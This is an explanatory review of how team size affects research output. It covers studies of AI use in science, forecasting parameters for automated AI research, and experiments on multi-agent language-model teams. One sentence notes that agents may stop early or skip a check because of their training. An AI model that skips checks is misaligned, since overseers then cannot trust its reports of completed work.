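Four other studies compare teams directly. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, found that projects using AI have larger teams. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in a much larger study of published papers, *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, found that teams using AI are smaller. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, looked for signs of AI in the writing. Bianchini and Coroama (2026), in *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, examined who does what within a team.

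| Study | Sample | Measure of AI use | Difference in team size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinioun and colleagues | Funded and unfunded proposals to a large international funder | AI methods described in the proposal | Larger with AI |
| Hao and colleagues | 41.3 million natural science papers, 1980–2025 | AI methods detected from the title and abstract | 1.33 fewer authors (19%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 144,930 papers in PLOS and Nature Portfolio journals, 2020–2025 | Estimated share of text that AI modified | 0.26 fewer authors (4%) in matched papers |
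| Bianchini and Coroama | 117,211 papers in *PLOS ONE*, 2018–2025 | None; they compare papers before and after ChatGPT | From 6.62 to 6.23 authors (6%) |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because "using AI" means something different in each study. In a grant proposal, AI is often part of the research plan, and someone has to build or run it. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that projects with AI also took on a broader set of tasks and put more of their resources into people, which is broadly consistent with the scale effect. Because the sample includes rejected proposals, funders' preference for AI can't by itself explain the result. But ambitious projects have more uses for AI and also need more people, so ambition, rather than AI, may explain the larger teams.

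Hao and colleagues' study mostly covers older kinds of AI. The most common methods include support vector machines and convolutional neural networks, which sort data or recognise patterns, though language models are also among them. AI papers make up only 0.75% of the sample, and the study excludes mathematics and computer science, where Fourie expects the first peaks.

The 19% gap that Hao and colleagues found is the largest of the four, but it comes from comparing average team sizes without holding the type of project constant. A paper that applies a neural network to existing medical scans doesn't need anyone to recruit patients, but the same might be true if it analyzed those scans without a neural network. Hao and colleagues also found that researchers use AI most in areas with plenty of data. AI papers may therefore have fewer authors partly because their topics require fewer people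 to collect data.

### Detecting AI in the text

Zhang and colleagues compared papers that were more alike. They matched papers showing strong signs of AI-modified text with papers showing weaker signs. The matched papers came from the same journal and discipline, and their first and last authors had similar records. Papers with strong signs averaged 6.13 authors, and those with weaker signs averaged 6.39. In the Nature Portfolio journals alone, the gap was about the same size but not statistically significant.

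However, the detection is not very reliable. A paper counts as having strong signs of AI use if it scores above 95% of papers from before ChatGPT, so about 5% of papers written without AI should also pass. Only 1,581 of the 14,583 later Nature Portfolio papers passed, so up to 43% of those that passed could be false positives. For PLOS, the figure is up to 16%. Bianchini and Coroama tried two similar detection methods and abandoned them, partly because the methods flagged papers published before language models were available.

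False alarms would usually make a real difference look smaller, so they don't explain why AI-assisted papers have fewer authors. Team size might instead affect AI use, since a pair of researchers with no fluent English writer has more reason to use AI than a team of eight that includes one. Zhang and colleagues adjusted for whether the first and last authors worked in English-speaking countries, but not for who else could have edited the paper. They also cite a study by Ben-Zion and colleagues, which found that teams of non-native English speakers shrank after ChatGPT's release. This suggests that AI may be replacing some co-authors who helped with the language, though such people make up only a small part of most teams.

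### Who does what within a team

Author lists can't show whether the people who remain work differently. Bianchini and Coroama grouped the contribution statements in *PLOS ONE* into six kinds of task and compared each year with 2022, holding team size constant.

By 2025, the share of a team credited with developing the ideas and methods had fallen by 2.6 percentage points, and the share credited with writing by 2.7 points. Each drop equals about a quarter of a person in a team of ten. Authors also contributed to an average of 0.08 fewer kinds of task, and their tasks overlapped less with their colleagues' tasks. Participation in data work and coding had been rising before 2022 and then stalled. A stall is odd if AI coding tools were already replacing people, because the largest drop might be expected in this work.

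The best evidence that AI was involved is that the changes came from new teams. Groups with exactly the same members as on an earlier paper showed no clear departure from their previous trend, perhaps because they already had settled roles, while new teams could plan around AI from the start. Between 2018–2019 and 2024–2025, the average size of new teams fell from 6.90 to 6.43 authors, while that of established teams rose from 4.19 to 4.85.

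But every team in the study could use ChatGPT after November 2022, so the study has no unaffected comparison group. The average career length of the journal's authors also fell over the period, from 19.1 to 17.6 years. The earlier trend is uncertain too. Bianchini and Coroama left 2020 and 2021 out of their before-and-after averages because the pandemic disrupted collaboration, yet those two years supply half the points on the 2018–2021 trend line. Their finding that work within teams shifted after 2022 is fairly convincing, but the case that language models caused the shift is weaker.

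### Replacing a partner with AI

In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 776 professionals at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble to develop product ideas alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side.

Individuals with AI did about as well as pairs without it. Adding a human partner to someone with AI made only a small difference to average quality, but pairs with AI were more likely to produce the very best ideas. Without AI, research and development staff proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones, but both groups produced balanced proposals when they used it.

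This experiment is the strongest evidence that AI can replace a specialist teammate, because it assigned access to AI at random. If one person with AI can match two people, output per person on that task doubles. But participants only had to propose product ideas in a short exercise, not build or test them. A company might drop the second person if it only needs proposals that are good on average, but keep both if it wants a single outstanding idea.

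### What this means for the burden of knowledge

In the burden-of-knowledge model, AI that supplies knowledge from other specialties would broaden each person's expertise without more years of study. In the earlier example, teams averaged 1.8 people when each person could cover 40% of the circle of knowledge. If AI raised that coverage to 60%, the average would fall to 1.4. Smaller teams after AI would therefore support the theory, as long as the people no longer on the teams had been included for their specialist knowledge.

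The Procter & Gamble result fits this well, since AI supplied much of what the partner from the other department would have known. Hao and colleagues' result fits less well. About two thirds of the authors missing from AI papers were junior researchers, who had not yet led a project. Some juniors have rare skills, but many do work that their seniors already understand well. The AI in those papers may mostly have saved labour, which is weak evidence about how much anyone needs to know, and help with writing is even weaker evidence.

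The statements in *PLOS ONE* record what people did on one paper, which can differ from what they know, so the narrower roles don't necessarily mean that researchers are becoming more specialised in their knowledge. Bianchini and Coroama argue that AI widens the range of tasks researchers can do but, by making work easier to hand over, narrows the range they actually do. If they are right, counting people's tasks is no longer a good way to measure the breadth of their expertise.

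The larger teams in grant proposals are also compatible with the theory. Machine learning is another specialty a project may need, so adopting it can add to the burden before relieving any. People with broader expertise may also have broader ideas, which would keep teams from shrinking. The theory could less easily explain teams that kept all their specialists on projects no broader than before, even though each member could get the others' knowledge from AI. That would suggest that those teams had stayed together because of equipment, funding rules or habit.

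## Would the causes of diminishing returns in human teams apply to AI workers?

AI workers would avoid some of the causes but not others. Copies of one model need no separate training and have little reason to slack, but they can repeat each other's work, overlook the same things and wait for the same experiment. These problems get worse as the number of workers grows. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after AI can do all of AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones.

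### Training and expertise

Human researchers each need their own education, and under the burden-of-knowledge account they can master only part of a field. AI companies train a model once, and a thousand copies need no more training than one because they all start with the same weights, the learned numbers that store the model's knowledge. That knowledge is also broader than any person's, since the same model can work on protein chemistry, statistics and chip design. In Jones's economic model, this is like giving every worker great breadth with almost no extra training, so that most ideas need only one worker.

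This removes one cause of diminishing returns, but it also removes the main benefit of human teams, which is that a new member may know something the others don't. Copies of a model all start out with the same knowledge, so if the model can't do some step of a project, adding copies won't supply the missing skill. The benefit of using more copies has to come from dividing the work or from what each copy learns while doing it.

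Narrow expertise can also return in a milder form among AI workers. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a large project's code, experiment logs and background papers may exceed that limit. If a model can take in 1 million tokens (words or pieces of words) and the project's records total 5 million, at least five copies are needed to hold all the records at once, and each copy specialises in its own part. Summaries help, but they omit details that may matter later. This specialisation is much easier to undo than a person's, because a copy can read a different part of the records in minutes, while a chemist needs years to become a statistician.

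### Communication, effort and credit

People explain things to each other slowly and lose detail, while AI agents can pass on exact code and results in seconds. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) suggests that agents might also share activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it works, instead of putting everything into words. Its rough guess is that better coordination could bring a 3- to 10-fold gain, though no experiment supports that figure.

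Reading still takes computation. An agent that receives 1,000 tokens from each of 500 colleagues has to process half a million tokens before doing any work of its own. In the earlier arithmetic, each colleague took up 2% of a member's time, and a team's total output peaked at 25 or 26 people. If each colleague takes up only 0.02% of an agent's time, the peak moves to about 2,500 agents, who together do the work of 1,250 agents that spend no time on communication. Reducing the time spent on each colleague to a hundredth therefore allows teams to be about a hundred times larger, but it doesn't remove the limit. AI teams can avoid the limit as human organisations do, by having each worker follow only a few others.

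Reduced effort should be less of a problem for AI agents than it was for the volunteers pulling a rope, because agents don't get physically tired and few have anything like a career to protect. *Parallel Primitives for Multi-Agent Workflows*, a Doubleword blog post, argues that developers have mostly avoided giving language models self-interest. If so, running a team of them is more like dividing a task among many obedient processors, which computer scientists have studied for decades, than like designing incentives for employees.

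Even an obedient agent with no selfish motive may stop early or skip a check because of how its developers trained it. The companies that own the agents also compete for profit and credit, as human laboratories do. If five companies keep their results secret, all five may assign their agents to the same problem, even if the agents within each company cooperate well.

### Duplicated work and shared blind spots

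Suppose a field has 100 equally promising directions, and 100 researchers each pick one at random. On average, they cover only about 63 directions because some researchers make the same choice. With AI workers, a single coordinating agent could reduce this overlap by assigning each worker a different direction. But copies with the same training and instructions may all prefer the same few directions, so they could overlap more than human researchers, whose differences in background and taste spread them out without planning.

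Copies that check each other's work face a similar problem. If one copy misses an error in a proof because of a gap in its training, the next will probably miss it too, so a thousand reviews may find little more than the first few. Trammell (2026) suggests in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. Copies of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 might be limited in the same way, even if each were as smart as Einstein.

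Phil Trammell, head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, considers the lack of diversity among AI copies a severe but not permanent limitation of current AI. Developers can alter artificial neural networks far more easily than anyone can alter a brain, so further training should eventually make AI teams more diverse than human ones. But that diversity would make the teams harder to coordinate. Copies are easy to coordinate partly because they are identical, and agents that have learned different things would have more to explain to each other.

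### Steps that have to wait

Some work can't start until earlier work has finished. A biologist has to see how one set of cells responds before choosing the next experiment, and much of the computation in training an AI model depends on the results of earlier computation. More workers can run more experiments at once, but they can't shorten a series where each experiment depends on the last.

Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, describes this limit using Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast, the whole project speeds up by

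1 / (1 − f + f/S)

When AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, for example, the whole project goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Infinitely fast AI would raise that only to 1.67. Duraisamy calls the analysis simplistic, partly because the bottlenecks may change. AI might, for instance, design a better experiment that replaces five others. Forethought also notes that better algorithms have historically made AI experiments and training runs more efficient.

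Waiting limits both human and AI teams, but it makes up more of the total time once everything else gets faster. If a project takes six months of thinking and six months of growing cells, and AI does the thinking 100 times as fast, the thinking takes about two days and nearly all the remaining time is waiting. This is one reason *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) predicts that AI will speed up mathematics and computer science more than particle physics or drug development, where experiments are slow or expensive.

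### The parallelization exponent

Growth models usually combine several of these causes into a single number, the parallelization exponent λ. The standard equation is

growth rate of technology = constant × (number of researchers)^λ × (level of technology)^(−β)

Here β measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances, and λ measures how much researchers get in each other's way at any one moment. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. Lower values have a large effect when there are many researchers:

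| λ | Gain from doubling the researchers | 1,000 researchers equal one working |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 4 times as fast |
| 0.4 | 32% | 16 times as fast |
| 0.6 | 52% | 63 times as fast |
| 0.8 | 74% | 251 times as fast |
| 1.0 | 100% | 1,000 times as fast |

An exponent that is reasonable for modest changes in the number of researchers can be badly wrong for very large ones. The exponent in the 0.4 row implies that 1,000 researchers are worth 100 who work 2.5 times as fast. It also implies that they are worth one person who thinks 16 times as fast, which looks absurd and is much harder to believe.

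λ concerns all the researchers working in a field at once, whatever the size of their teams, so studies of authors per paper don't measure it. A field can form larger teams without gaining researchers, or double its researchers without changing team size, and only the doubling would provide evidence about λ.

The exponent of 0.57 that Cook and colleagues found for British biology groups describes what happens as one group gets larger. It is not an estimate of λ, because it leaves out duplication between groups. If two laboratories publish the same discovery, each adds a paper to its total, but the field gains only one discovery.

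### Where forecasters get their values

Forethought uses a λ of 0.6 in its model of an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid AI progress driven by AI systems doing AI research. In online discussions, forecasters have also defended central values of 0.4 and about 0.55, while admitting that there is little evidence to settle the matter. One forecaster, who treated 0.4 as about the lowest plausible value, recalled that it came from studies of software engineering. If so, it may describe teams rather than a whole field.

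Forecasters don't always mean the same thing by these numbers. In Forethought's model, progress depends on both researchers and the computing power they use for experiments, and researchers account for half of it. Doubling the researchers while computing power stays fixed therefore multiplies the pace by 2^(0.6 × 0.5), or 2^0.3, a gain of about 23%. A forecaster who quotes 0.3 for the combined effect may therefore agree with one who quotes 0.6 for researchers alone.

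Economists' estimates are mostly lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined many studies and found an average exponent of about 0.2, with some signs of publication bias. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.56, many of them based on patents, which are a poor measure of progress. Spending can also rise without buying more research, for example when salaries go up, and this makes research look less productive than it is. Low estimates may therefore partly reflect poor measurement rather than duplicated work.

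A more basic problem is that λ and β can't be estimated separately when growth is steady. Suppose a field's researchers and its technology both grow by 20% a year. The equation then fits perfectly whether λ and β are both 0.2 or both 0.8. But if the number of researchers suddenly rose 1,000-fold, progress would be 4 times as fast with the first pair of values and 251 times as fast with the second. Distinguishing between them would require a large, uneven change in research effort, and such changes are rare.

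In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) applied several statistical methods to data that included the chess program Stockfish. They report that it is often impossible to reject a λ of zero, which would mean that research effort makes no difference. That is implausible, so the result mostly shows how weak the data are. It is also often unclear which researchers to count. For chess programs, one could count only the people working on the best programs or everyone who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the first group can grow much faster than the second.

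Many forecasters avoid the problem by using the ratio λ/β, which they can estimate by dividing the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) both use this approach. In these models, the ratio helps determine whether AI progress can keep accelerating on its own, while λ mainly affects how quickly it does so. But the ratio is also hard to estimate well for the most advanced AI, as *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) points out.

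The ratio also comes from periods when people did nearly all of the research. Applying it to AI workers assumes that they add to progress in the same way as people. They might have a higher λ because they communicate better, or a lower one because they think too much alike. No historical data can show which. The range of 0.4 to 0.6 is a set of informed guesses about human research, so the right value for AI could easily lie outside it.

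### Trammell's ceiling

Trammell objects more fundamentally to forecasts based on λ, arguing that no constant exponent can be right once there are enough researchers. A factory that doubles its workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many chairs, because it can do the same thing twice. In research, however, a second copy of a blueprint is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if someone can divide the work into different useful tasks, have people or agents do them at the same time, and combine the results.

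The standard equation allows for diminishing returns but sets no limit on the pace of progress. Even with λ at 0.4, about 32 million times as many researchers would make progress 1,000 times as fast. Trammell doubts that adding enough researchers could always produce such a speedup. For example, a robot factory could employ every engineer in the world and still not double its productivity in ten minutes, because the engineers would have to find, build and test possible improvements, probably over several rounds.

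Trammell therefore adds what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing, coordinating and recombining research. At any moment, it sets a ceiling on how many researchers a field can use:

useful research effort = the smaller of (available research effort, the ceiling)

If a field can use 10,000 researchers and a company provides a million AI workers, 990,000 of them add nothing. Doubling the number of AI workers wouldn't help, but a tool that let the field use 20,000 would double the useful effort. A good enough simulator, for example, would let the robot factory test many changes at once. Trammell also gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate several AI agents so that one project can use more computing power.

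The earlier example of 100 research directions shows why a ceiling can be hard to see in advance. The last column gives the value of λ that someone would estimate by doubling the number of researchers in that row:

| Researchers | Directions covered if they choose at random | Directions covered if someone assigns them | λ from doubling, random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 | 10 | 0.93 |
| 50 | 39.5 | 50 | 0.68 |
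| 100 | 63.4 | 100 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 86.6 | 100 | 0.18 |
| 400 | 98.2 | 100 | 0.03 |

In this field, 10,000 researchers could cover only about 1.6 times as many directions as 100 could. Someone who had watched the field grow from 50 researchers to 100 would estimate a λ of 0.68 and predict about 23 times as many. Good coordination prevents duplication but doesn't raise the ceiling of 100 directions. To raise it, someone has to find new directions or split the existing ones into smaller pieces.

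Trammell argues that even with enormous numbers of computer chips, AI workers could not get around the ceiling by running every possible experiment at once, because there are far too many possibilities. If each of a model's 10 trillion parameters (its adjustable numbers) were either zero or one, there would be 2 to the power of 10 trillion possible models. With today's technology, a device that stored them all would be so large that light would take far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

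### What could raise the ceiling

Trammell accepts that AI workers have large advantages over people. New copies can start with the same weights and the same information about a project, so they don't need years of education or onboarding, and they can share code and experiment logs directly. Unlike human researchers, they presumably won't leave to start a competing company. Trammell expects that switching from human to AI researchers could produce a large one-time jump in the number of researchers a field can use. After that, the number of AI researchers might keep growing faster than the number the field can use.

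This matters most when AI improves itself. Better algorithms let the same computers run more AI researchers, who then find still better algorithms. Standard models predict that this loop will accelerate if algorithms have historically improved faster than research effort has grown. With a ceiling, the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

| Parallelization technology improves | What happens to progress |
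|---|---|
| At least as fast as research effort grows | It accelerates as the standard model predicts |
| More slowly than research effort, but faster than technology in general | It still accelerates, but less quickly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | It may become faster, but it doesn't keep accelerating |

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes a simple simulation in which full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere lead within six years to a singularity, where economic growth accelerates without limit. A ceiling that rose too slowly could delay or prevent this.

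There is almost certainly a ceiling on how many researchers a field can usefully employ at one moment, but it is much less clear that AI research will reach it soon. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the bigger constraint in the past, so historical data can't show where the ceiling is. It could be just above the number of people working today or a million times higher. It is also a simplification to say that researchers above the ceiling add nothing, because they could check results or repeat doubtful experiments.

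Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as finding ways to train a small language model more efficiently. The number at which extra agents mostly repeat each other's work would give an idea of the ceiling. But *An apple picking model for AI R&D* warns that current models probably can't do all of AI research by themselves. Extra agents might stop helping because none of them can do the hardest parts, and the result would then be a poor guide to a future model that can.

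### More copies, or faster and smarter ones

Other forecasters reply that counting copies misses most of what AI will change. If a task has ten steps that each depend on the one before, one faster worker can finish it sooner than ten ordinary workers can. Forethought models the effects of both number and speed in a scenario where each human researcher is replaced with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. With λ at 0.6, the extra copies make software progress 2.8 times as fast, while the extra speed makes it 5.5 times as fast. Faster thinking speeds up progress less than 30-fold because the computing power for experiments stays the same.

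Other values of λ change only the contribution from copies:

| λ | Speed-up from 30 times as many copies | Speed-up from thinking 30 times as fast | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 5.5 | 7.7 |
| 0.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.8 |
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 5.5 | 15 |
| 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 30 |

A company that could trade copies for speed should therefore give up a lot of them. At a λ of 0.6, doubling every copy's speed is worthwhile even if it means losing two thirds of the copies, and at 0.4, even if it means losing four fifths. These results follow from the model's assumption that faster thinking avoids the penalty for working in parallel, so they aren't evidence that it does. The assumption is reasonable for a chain of reasoning, but less so for a worker who spends most of the day waiting for experiments.

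Making AI workers more intelligent might help more than adding copies. Forethought estimates that a doubling of training efficiency, if used to build a more capable model, is worth about as much as two doublings of the number of copies. The estimate draws on small machine-learning experiments, which suggest 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity, which suggest 2.5. Forethought calls such conversions speculative.

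Some forecasters use this idea to defend a constant λ against Trammell's objection. They agree that adding identical copies would eventually stop helping, but most of the "extra researchers" in their models represent smarter researchers rather than literal copies. A constant exponent may be about right if greater intelligence keeps helping after extra copies no longer do. That may be true, but it replaces one uncertain assumption with another. Cunningham and colleagues say that the returns to intelligence are poorly understood. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Jones argues that these returns depend on which research tasks AI can do, how productive it is at them, and how severe the remaining bottlenecks are.

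Tadepalli argues that numbers can't always replace ability. In the standard model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and divides research into tasks instead, some of which only people can do. Even unlimited AI labour then can't raise research output beyond a certain point, because people still have to do the remaining tasks:

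| Share of tasks AI can do | Maximum output if tasks can partly substitute for each other | Maximum output if they can't |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 times as much | 2 times |
| 75% | 35 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 10 times |

The middle column uses Tadepalli's main estimate of how easily more work on one task can make up for less on another. The last column gives the same limits as Amdahl's law for infinitely fast AI. This ceiling differs from Trammell's because smarter models raise it by doing more of the tasks, while Trammell's would remain even if AI could do all of them.

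Tadepalli finds that a lasting acceleration of research requires AI to become both more capable and more efficient. If AI takes on more tasks while total computing power stays fixed, each task gets less of it. Greater efficiency allows the same computers to do more research on tasks AI can already do, much as population growth would provide more human researchers. Efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations, which covered a wide range of plausible values.

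This counts against the view that the amount of AI labour will soon stop mattering. However, Tadepalli's measure of efficiency includes both better work and more work on the same task, so some of the apparent shortage of copies could be a shortage of quality. The model also keeps λ constant, which leaves out Trammell's ceiling. If the ceiling is low, additional copies would be worth much less than Tadepalli's results suggest, and making each worker faster or smarter would matter more.

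## What happens to performance when AI agents are added to a team?

Adding a few AI agents often improves results, but each further agent usually adds less, and large teams sometimes do worse than small ones. How soon this happens depends on what the extra agents do. Developers can give every agent the same question and pool the answers, or divide one long task among the agents. Pooling works poorly when copies of a model make the same mistakes. When agents divide a task, they use some of their computation to message each other, and there may be no agent responsible for checking the combined work.

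### How many opinions a team really has

Suppose 31 agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The majority will be right about 87% of the time if their errors are unrelated, but only 60% of the time, no better than a single agent, if they all always give the same answer.

Effective team size shows where a team falls between these extremes. It is the number of fully independent agents that would supply as much information as a given team whose answers are correlated:

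effective team size = N / (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

Here *N* is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between any two agents' answers. The formula comes from survey sampling. If the agents are independent, the variance of the share who are right is proportional to 1/*N*. Correlation multiplies that variance by 1 + (*N* − 1)ρ because shared errors don't cancel out, so the team is only as reliable as a smaller team of independent agents.

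| Agents | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 30 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 |
| No limit | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

With a correlation (ρ) of 0.8, a team of 30 agents has an effective size of about 1.2, only slightly larger than that of a team of two. If ρ stays constant as the team grows, effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, measured the effective size of teams of up to 30 agents. They mostly used small open models (7 to 32 billion parameters) on hard multiple-choice questions, graduate-level science questions and mathematical word problems. Each agent answered alone and then revised its answer twice. In the debate condition, agents saw other agents' answers before revising. In one control, each agent saw its own previous answer presented as another agent's,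 and in a second control it saw answers to unrelated questions.

With the main model, the effective size of debating teams levelled off at about 1.2 on both kinds of multiple-choice question and 1.8 on the word problems. In the control conditions, 30 agents reached an effective size of about 6 on the word problems. Reading each other's answers made the agents more alike. Reading many answers in a few rounds had about the same effect as reading a few answers in many rounds, so long as the total was the same.

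Teams of AI agents that debated were no more accurate than the controls. On the word problems, accuracy rose from 10% for a single agent to about 26% with debate and 28% when agents saw only their own earlier answers, so the improvement didn't depend on what other agents had written.

Effective size can be a misleading guide to accuracy, because Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated it mainly from the variety of a team's answers. Thirty agents that all give the right answer count as one. A small reasoning model that answered 87% of the multiple-choice questions correctly on its own had an effective size of 1.02 in debating teams of five, largely because the agents already agreed on correct answers. On the word problems, varied wrong answers raise effective size. When Bertalanič and Fortuna calculated it from which agents were right instead of what they answered, it hit a ceiling in every condition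 on those problems.

Teams that mixed models from three families did better on this measure. Their estimated ceiling rose from 1.2 to 1.9 on the multiple-choice questions and from 1.8 to 2.9 on the word problems. Changing how agents communicated didn't raise accuracy. But the benefit of mixing models looks smaller when measured by how often two agents agree. In mixed teams of 30 on the multiple-choice questions, that correlation was still 0.84, which gives an effective size of about 1.2. The three models mostly chose the same answers, even though they came from different developers.

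Mixing models can also bring in weaker members. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing task. Under a central coordinator, mixed teams scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams using only the stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger members.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also fitted the effective-size formula to published data on human groups, including Ringelmann's rope pullers. The implied correlations were 0.02 to 0.35 for people and 0.56 to 0.85 for debating agents. The higher correlations don't show that agents are worse teammates, because the human data mostly measure physical effort and the agent data measure variety of answers. Rope pullers lost output partly because they pulled less hard, whereas the agents lost variety because they agreed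 with each other. Bertalanič and Fortuna call the resemblance between human groups and agents a structural analogy.

### Teams built from a single model

Agents can also discuss a problem and let one of them write the answer. Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* with one to eight agents that all ran on the same model. The agents took turns for three rounds, each reading everything said so far. With models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, teams generally did worse than a single agent. With models about ten times as large, accuracy tended to rise and then fall as agents were added.

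Larger teams also produce longer conversations, which models may handle badly. To separate the effect of length from that of team size, Li and colleagues padded every conversation to the same length with neutral text. The larger Qwen model's score in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. The researchers conclude that coordination, not just length, causes the decline.

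The evidence for that peak is weak, because each score comes from 17 questions asked three times. The three percentages correspond to 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51, so chance could easily explain the differences. The evidence is stronger that the larger Llama model did worse on a reasoning subject with eight agents than with one, because its score fell by 27 percentage points, or 14 answers out of 51.

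### Keeping the best attempt

On some tasks, a program can score every attempt, so the agents don't need to vote on an answer. A developer can run many agents and keep the best result. Variety among the attempts is more useful here than in a vote, since one unusually good attempt is enough.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of running 100 agents: individually, in ten separate teams of ten, or in one team. Team members had no manager and shared notes on a forum. Each agent worked for 12 hours on one of 12 tasks, which included speeding up code for graphics chips, formalizing a mathematical proof and exploiting a browser flaw.

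The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and its average gain across all 12 was 27%. Much of that gain came from the proof task, where the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best separate agent scored 19.0. Without that task, the average gain is about 12%. Wang and colleagues also tried a single team of 100 on four of the tasks, and the ten small teams beat it by 8% to 30%. On all four, the single team did worse with 100 agents than with 64.

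Part of the small teams' advantage comes from having ten attempts to choose from. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected best score is the average plus a bonus that grows with the spread of scores and, slowly, with the number of attempts. On a task that involves classifying the nodes of a network, the figures are:

| Arrangement | Average score | Standard deviation | Attempts | Expected best |
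|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate agents | 52.1 | 11.8 | 100 | 82 |
| Ten teams of ten | 79.0 | 8.5 | 10 | 92 |

A single team of 100 gets one attempt, so it would have to average about 92 to match the small teams. It could therefore lose even if its members worked together better than those of an average team of ten.

Sharing notes helped too. On the same task, teams of ten averaged 79.0, while the best of ten agents working separately scored 69.1. Agents on a team reported what had worked and what had failed, and their teammates built on those reports. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying spreads good solutions quickly, but it can leave a large team with only one approach.

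The decline beyond 64 agents is less certain than the advantage of small teams. Wang and colleagues ran only one to five teams of each large size. In teams of 64 and 100, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so agents may have missed useful older ones. A better forum might have delayed or prevented the decline.

### Dividing a task under a fixed budget

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of teams that divide their work. They tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team: agents that didn't communicate, agents that debated, agents under a central coordinator, and agents that had a coordinator but could also message each other. Each team had the same total computation as the single agent, so each member could do less.

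| Task | Single agent's success rate | Best kind of team, relative to single agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Fixing software issues | 52% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read the news, another the company's official filings, and a third can look at its operations, and a coordinator can then combine their findings. Making an object in Minecraft, by contrast, takes a short series of steps, each dependent on the last. A single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and makes the object. Teams gave the lookup and an inventory check to separate agents, then used much of their budget on messages about steps that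 one agent could finish almost immediately.

On average, the teams did 0.3% worse than single agents. They tended to do worse where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, perhaps because there was less to gain. But with six sets of tasks, it is hard to separate the effect of a high success rate from the effect of the kind of work. The Minecraft task, for example, has both a high success rate for single agents and steps that must happen in order.

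**Communication.** Single agents took about 7 turns to finish, debating teams 26, centrally coordinated teams 28, and teams with both a coordinator and direct messages between agents 44. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve in which turns grow roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.72. At that rate, doubling a large team more than triples its turns, so under a fixed budget each turn has to be shorter.

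The exponent is less general than it looks because the curve uses averages from teams of one to four agents. Teams of three took 11 turns when the agents worked separately and 26 when they debated, so some of the apparent effect of team size could come from how the teams communicated. In a smaller test with up to nine agents, performance peaked at seven agents for teams using an older, cheaper Gemini model, and at fewer agents for debating teams using a stronger model.

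**Errors.** Kim and colleagues report an "error amplification" factor of 17.2 for agents that worked separately and 4.4 for those whose coordinator checked their work. The factor estimates how much extra work coordination failures caused, not how many more answers were wrong. Task failure rates differed far less. Single agents failed 53% of the time, separate agents 63% and centrally coordinated agents 54%.

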